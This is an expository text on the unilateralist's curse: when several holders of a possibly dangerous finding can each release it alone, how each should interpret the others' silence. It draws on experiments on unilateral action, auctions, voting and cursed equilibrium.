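Sharing a rule also affects the risk of release. Suppose five holders make independent errors, and each is equally likely to be naive, with a threshold of 0, or careful, with a threshold of 1.13. If their rules are also independent, at least one holder releases a finding with V = −1 in 37% of cases. If all five share a rule because they had the same training, the figure falls to 33%.

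The difference matters more to a holder trying to interpret silence. Suppose her estimate is 1, so her own evidence leads her to expect V to be 0.5. She has four colleagues whose errors are independent of hers and of one another's. If all four have considered release and follow the naive rule, the expected value of V in the decisive case is −0.54. Now suppose each colleague has a 50% chance of never having considered release. If these chances are independent, some of the four have probably considered release and rejected it, and the expected value is 0.05. If the four either all considered it or all overlooked it, the expected value is 0.44. In that case, their silence most likely means that none of them considered release, because four naive colleagues who had considered it would seldom all stay silent.

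Like a holder with correlated errors, a holder in this position should raise her threshold only a little, but for a different reason. Her colleagues have probably never assessed the finding. She could learn a great deal by asking one of them to look at it, because that judgment would be independent evidence, whereas a colleague who shared her errors would mostly repeat what she already believes.

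Neither kind of correlation gives careful holders a reason to abandon their best available rule. McLennan's theorem about voters with a common aim explains why the best rule for release is stable, and it holds even if the voters' private information is correlated.

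## Whether people make the correction: experiments and field data

A holder who makes the correction becomes more cautious as the number of other holders grows, while a naive holder uses the same threshold whatever the size of the group. Experimenters can therefore test for the correction by giving people private evidence of known accuracy and varying how many of them can act alone. They can also look for it in auctions and votes, where theory predicts how people will act if they reason from the case in which their own bid or vote is decisive.

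### A direct test

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, studied decisions in which any one person can guarantee that a risky event happens. Their motivating example is the horsepox virus, whose genome one team synthesized and published although other researchers might have refrained for biosecurity reasons. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847 more. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were economic games with laypeople. In every case, everyone who could act had the same goal but different information about whether acting would serve it.

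The participants did not behave optimally, and they showed two opposing tendencies. They often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. This is close to the naive rule, and it makes the event happen too often. But they also avoided sole responsibility for an unexpectedly bad outcome, and sometimes declined to act when acting seemed desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people typically fell victim to the curse. The second reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

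The fifth experiment in Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation from 2025, reproduces the game. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group must open B if any member chooses it, and otherwise opens A. Each member gets a private signal that points to one box and has a known reliability between 51% and 100%. She commits in advance to a threshold, the lowest reliability at which she will follow a signal for B. The prize is either one cent or one dollar. Choosing B corresponds to release, and leaving A in place to silence.

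The best shared threshold for this game follows from the same condition as before. Write the threshold as a fraction t, and treat all reliabilities from 50% to 100% as equally likely. If B holds the prize, a member leaves A in place with probability t². If A holds it, she does so with probability t(2 − t). A member whose signal for B is exactly at the threshold is indifferent when her own evidence and the silence of the other N − 1 members cancel out:

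t/(1 − t) × (t/(2 − t))^(N−1) = 1

For a single person the solution is a threshold of 50%, which a naive person would also use in a group of any size. The next table compares the solutions for larger groups with the average thresholds in Baldava's simulation, which roughly fit the experimental data. The range of group sizes comes from the simulation, so the figures for large groups show only what would happen if people kept behaving in the same way.

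| Number of members | Best shared threshold | Simulated average, one-cent prize | Simulated average, one-dollar prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| 5 | 82% | 76% | 80% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% | 80% |
| 20 | 93% | 76% | 81% |

If the fit is roughly right, these players are much more cautious than the naive rule implies, but their caution hardly depends on group size. As the group grows from three members to twenty, the best threshold rises by 19 percentage points, while the simulated one rises by less than half a point. People seem to want a comfortable margin of confidence before they act, and that margin happens to be right for a group of about three.

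The same habit does badly in larger groups. With a one-cent prize, the simulation's settings imply that a group of three wrongly opens B in about 21% of the rounds in which A holds the prize, compared with 19% if everyone uses the best shared threshold. For a group of twenty, the figures are about 78% and 9%.

Part of the damage comes from differences between people. The simulated thresholds have a standard deviation of 13.5 points, and the least cautious members open B most often. If all twenty used the average threshold, the figure would fall from 78% to 69%. A group can therefore look reasonably cautious on average and still have poor outcomes.

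### Fear of being the only one to blame

Raising the prize from one cent to one dollar makes a correct choice worth a hundred times more whichever box is right, so it gives players no reason to change their thresholds. The simulated players still raise theirs by more than four points, because they react to the size of the prize and not to what the others' silence would imply.

For a group of three, the higher threshold lowers the rate of wrongly opening B from 21% to 16% but raises the rate of wrongly leaving A in place from 21% to 28%. Both average thresholds are above the best threshold for three, so the extra caution prevents some harmful choices but causes a larger number of missed benefits. More caution would help in a group of twenty, but four extra points are far too few.

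The fear of being the only one to blame may also weaken as the group grows. Suppose A holds the prize and one simulated player wrongly opens B. The chance that nobody else made the same mistake is 86% in a group of three and 24% in a group of twenty. Someone with this fear therefore has much less to worry about in the large group, even though she should be most careful there. This would explain why Lewis and colleagues found that responsibility aversion helped when few people could act.

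In a newer experiment, described in Infobae's *La confianza disminuye cuando tomamos decisiones que afectan a otras personas* (2026), Bao, Edelson and Hare asked 357 volunteers in Zurich which of two circles contained more dots. In one version a correct answer affected only the volunteer's own reward, and in the other it also affected three other people. Volunteers were just as accurate when deciding for the group, but they felt less confident. Neither extra time nor feedback showing that they were equally accurate in both versions removed the difference in confidence. When volunteers could hand the decision to "experts", they did so more often as their confidence fell.

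Lower confidence favours silence in a decision about release, whereas in the dots task it favours neither circle. A holder who feels 70% sure when her evidence warrants 80% will act as if she had raised her threshold. She may think of her silence as leaving the matter to people who know better, and sometimes she is right. But the loss of confidence comes from caring about the consequences for others, so it would be just as large for a lone holder, who has nobody to defer to and no reason to make the correction.

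### Bidders who win and lose money

Auction experiments have tested the correction for much longer, and Kagel and Levin summarise the results in *Winner's Curse*. Inexperienced bidders are quite susceptible to the curse in sealed-bid auctions for items with a common value, and they do no better in a game about corporate takeovers.

The takeover game shows the mistake with a single buyer. In the standard version, a company's value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the owner knows it. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer, who makes one offer. The owner accepts any offer that covers the company's value to her. If she accepts an offer of 60, the company is worth at most 60 to her, so on average it is worth 30 to her and 45 to the buyer, who loses 15. The offer looks attractive because the company is worth 75 to the buyer on average across all possible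 values, including those at which the owner would refuse. Any positive offer, if accepted, loses a quarter of its amount on average, so the buyer should offer nothing.

With enough experience, bidders learn to avoid the curse, but only in the kind of auction they have practised. According to Kagel and Levin, people who have learned to avoid losses against three rivals suffer the curse again against six, where the correction should be larger.

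The earlier model of four oil companies shows how this can happen. When estimates are off by at most 12, the winner in equilibrium earns 4.8 on average with four bidders and 3 with seven. Suppose everyone has learned from auctions with four bidders to bid 8 less than their estimate. The highest of four estimates is 7.2 too high on average, so the winner makes 0.8 and has no reason to think anything is wrong. With seven bidders, the highest estimate is 9 too high on average, so a winner who still subtracts 8 loses 1 per auction. The bidders have learned how much to subtract without learning why. Players in the box game similarly kept a threshold that suited a small group when they played in larger ones.

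Bidders suffer from the curse as much as before when everyone knows that one rival is an insider who knows the item's exact value, although the insider will let them win mainly when the item is worth less than they bid. Bidders do better in open auctions with rising prices, where they watch rivals drop out, so they can evidently use bad news once they see it. That experience does not help them afterwards in sealed-bid auctions, where they would have to imagine the same news.

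In theory, a public estimate of the item's value should raise the price, as the information in an open auction does. Kagel and Levin report that it does so with experienced bidders but lowers the price with inexperienced ones, presumably because it shows the most optimistic bidders that they have overestimated the item. This suggests that a published assessment of a type of finding could restrain naive holders from release when they would never correct for the silence of others.

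### Experienced companies

Kagel and Levin report that even experienced industry executives suffered from the curse in the laboratory as much as students did. Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Writers have claimed to find the curse in the sale of book rights, baseball's free-agent market, corporate takeovers and real estate auctions, but in each field the data may be unreliable and other explanations may fit.

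The Gulf oil leases are an unusually good case because a tract's later output of oil and gas shows roughly what it was worth. Kenneth Hendricks, Joris Pinkse and Robert Porter (2003) used such data in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* to test bids from 1954 to 1970 against the theory. They concluded that the companies were aware of the winner's curse and bid in a way largely consistent with equilibrium. This is hard to reconcile with the poor returns that Capen and his co-authors complained of in the Gulf.

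Kagel and Levin see enough parallels between laboratory results and anomalies in field data to believe that the curse also occurs in real markets. The laboratory and field evidence need not conflict, however. An oil company employs specialists, bids on many tracts and eventually finds out what each one held. Its staff could learn to bid well for offshore leases and still do badly in an unfamiliar laboratory auction, because what bidders learn in one setting tends not to carry over to others. Competition also drives out companies that keep overpaying. Holders of a dangerous finding have none of these aids. They seldom face the same kind of decision twice, and nothing removes the over-optimistic ones before they decide.

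### Voters who know when to abstain

People have done much better in experiments on voting. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory with 56 Princeton students, who voted in groups of seven on which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Before each vote, every student looked at one ball, whose colour had a 25% chance of revealing the right jar and otherwise revealed nothing. Each student could then vote for either jar or abstain. Everyone in the group received 80 cents if the majority of votes cast were for the right jar, and 5 cents if not.

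In some rounds a computer added two or four votes for jar 1, whichever jar was correct. These votes stand in for partisans, whom uninformed voters should offset by voting for jar 2. In half of the sessions the two jars were equally likely, and in the rest jar 1 had a prior probability of five in nine. The table compares the behaviour of uninformed students with the equilibrium.

| Chance that jar 1 is right | Computer votes for jar 1 | Abstention, predicted | Abstention, observed | Votes for jar 2, predicted | Votes for jar 2, observed |
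|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 100% | 91% | 0% | 8% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 64% | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 24% | 19% | 76% | 77% |
| 5/9 | 0 | 100% | 73% | 0% | 7% |
| 5/9 | 2 | 67% | 63% | 33% | 30% |
| 5/9 | 4 | 27% | 38% | 73% | 58% |

The first row is weak evidence, because a student with no idea which jar is right might abstain without thinking about anyone else. The bottom row is stronger evidence. Jar 1 was the better guess, so a student who went by her own information would have voted for it or abstained, but 58% voted for jar 2 and only 4% for jar 1. A student could hardly have chosen jar 2 without considering how the computer's votes and the informed votes would combine.

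In the fourth row the students were further from the equilibrium, with 20% of uninformed votes going to jar 1. A calculation from the rules shows that such a vote hurts the group when the other uninformed students abstain. There is an 18% chance that none of the other six is informed, and the vote then replaces a coin toss with a guess that is right five times in nine. This raises the group's chance of success by 1 percentage point overall. But there is a 36% chance that exactly one of the six is informed. If jar 2 is right, the vote then turns that student's correct choice into a tie, which lowers the group's chance of success by 7.9 points overall. The mistake therefore costs each member about five cents on average.

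This mistake was more common in one of the two sessions, where 30% of uninformed votes in these rounds went to jar 1, compared with 10% in the other. It became less common with practice. Battaglini and colleagues conclude that voters act as if they know about the curse and adjust for it, though incompletely and with some differences between individuals.

The experiment on unanimous juries mentioned earlier, from Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, is closer to release. Many jurors voted to convict against their own evidence, and unlike the uninformed students, they had an opinion to set aside, as holders do. Battaglini and colleagues describe the committees as small, with members who had equally good information and could not abstain.

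Results like these support the claim in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* that people behave quite rationally in various contexts. But in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, which tested unilateral action itself, people usually acted too often.

### Why voters seem to do better than bidders

The difference probably comes from the tasks rather than the people, since both literatures rely heavily on students. When the same people play a jury game and a common-value auction, their play in one has little to do with their play in the other, so skill at one task doesn't seem to carry over.

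An uninformed voter in the Princeton experiment knew that she had no information and that any informed voter was certain to be right, so she had no opinion to give up. A bidder always has an estimate and can't tell from it that it is the highest. The voter also had only three options, so she could choose correctly without calculating anything. A bidder who understands that she should bid less must still work out how much less, and if she subtracts 8 when she should have subtracted 9, she loses money.

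Individual mistakes also affect auctions more than elections. A majority vote can come out right despite a few foolish votes if most of the others are sensible. In an auction, the bidder who corrects least is the most likely to win, so the outcome reflects the worst reasoning among the bidders. The bidders' results would therefore look worse even if voters and bidders were equally prone to error.

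Like an auction, release can go wrong because of a single naive participant. If one of five holders is naive and the other four are careful, the chance that somebody releases a finding with V = −1 is 21%, compared with 8% if all five are careful. Like a bidder, a holder also has her own estimate, which may look convincing. But she has only two options and shares her aim with the other holders, as the voters did, so her decision is easier to get right than a bidder's.

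### Not seeing what silence means

Two explanations for these mistakes have different consequences for holders. The first is *cursed equilibrium*, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced in a 2005 paper of that name. In a cursed equilibrium, people correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A cursed holder may know that her colleague stays silent half the time, yet treat that silence as if it had little to do with the colleague's estimate.

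Eyster and Rabin measure this with a number χ (the Greek letter chi) between 0 and 1. A person gives weight χ to the mistaken idea that others' actions are unrelated to their information, and weight 1 − χ to the truth. With the usual prior and normal errors, a holder at the threshold T is then indifferent when

χ × E(V | my estimate is T) + (1 − χ) × E(V | my estimate is T, all others are below T) = 0

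This is the corrected rule at χ = 0 and the naive rule, which uses only her own evidence, at χ = 1. For two holders, the earlier condition becomes aΦ(a)/φ(a) = (1 − χ)/3, where a is again T/√6. The table shows the calculated thresholds when all holders are equally cursed.

| Degree of cursedness (χ) | Threshold, two holders | Threshold, five holders | Chance that one of five releases if V = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
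| 0 | 0.54 | 1.13 | 8% |
| 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 22% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 58% |

A group of half-cursed holders avoids most of the harm that naive holders do, even though its members account for only half of the connection between silence and evidence. They also raise their thresholds as the group grows, but by less than they should. The nearly constant thresholds in Baldava's simulation look more like full cursedness plus a fixed margin of caution than half-cursedness.

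The second explanation is a failure of *contingent thinking*, which means working out what would be true if some event happened. A person may understand that rivals drop out because their estimates are low, but not consider what she could infer from their dropping out until it happens. The naive buyer in the takeover game makes this mistake if she forgets to consider what she could infer from the owner's acceptance.

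Gary Charness and Dan Levin (2009) separated the two explanations in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* by turning a simple version of the takeover game into a choice problem for one person, in which a fixed rule decides whether an offer succeeds. There is no other player whose reasoning could be misjudged, so cursedness in Eyster and Rabin's sense cannot cause an error. People still overbid, and Charness and Levin attribute this largely to difficulty in reasoning about events that have not happened yet.

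In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa (2014) had subjects vote alongside computers that followed known rules. When everyone voted at once, subjects had to imagine the case in which their vote was pivotal, and most failed to draw the right conclusion from it. Subjects did much better when they saw the computers' votes before choosing, which gave them the same information without requiring them to imagine it.

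Louis (2025), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, measured both cursed reasoning and failures of contingent thinking in the same people. Many participants failed at contingent thinking without being cursed, and a similar fraction reasoned in a cursed way. Neither mistake therefore accounts for all victims of the winner's curse.

The two kinds of holder need different information. In the earlier example, the fifth laboratory has an estimate of +0.4, and its four naive colleagues all have negative estimates. If the fifth laboratory had only failed to imagine their silence, a message that all four had considered the finding and decided against release would stop it. A fully cursed laboratory would release despite the message, because it would not infer anything about the others' evidence from their decisions. It would need to hear the four estimates, or the reasons behind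 them.

### How far the games resemble real findings

The correction is easier in these games than outside the laboratory in several ways. The experimenters fix the prior, the accuracy of each signal and the number of players, and they ensure that the players' errors are independent. A holder of a dangerous finding may know none of these things, and she may not even know that other holders exist. Players also get practice. The Princeton students voted 30 times, ten times under each set of rules, and much of their learning came early in each set. A holder may decide about release only once, and if she stays silent, she may never find out whether release would have done good.

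The games also leave out private rewards for acting. A player who opened box B gained nothing that the rest of the group did not, whereas a scientist who publishes first gets the credit. Such rewards would make real holders release more often than players do. If people act too often even when they know the odds and have no private motive, they probably also do so when the odds are unknown and they have something to gain personally.

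Other differences favour caution. A wrong choice in the box game cost a dollar at most, while a holder may fear that she will cause an epidemic. If responsibility aversion grows with the stakes, a few holders of an extremely dangerous finding could be as careful as they should be, or more so. A game with a one-dollar prize is weak evidence of how far that effect extends. Holders can also often consult colleagues, take time over the decision or submit a paper to an editor, while players in these games decide alone. When holders can safely find out what others think, doing so can make up for poor reasoning about the decisive case.

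The scenario studies by Lewis and colleagues are closer to real decisions in one way, because some participants had jobs that involve serious decisions on behalf of others. Their answers, like the bids of executives in the laboratory, give some reason to doubt that the problem is confined to students. But answering a hypothetical question puts nobody's career or safety at risk, and fear of blame is probably weaker in a survey than in a real decision. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people neglect the number of other holders than they are of how often real holders release findings they should have kept secret.
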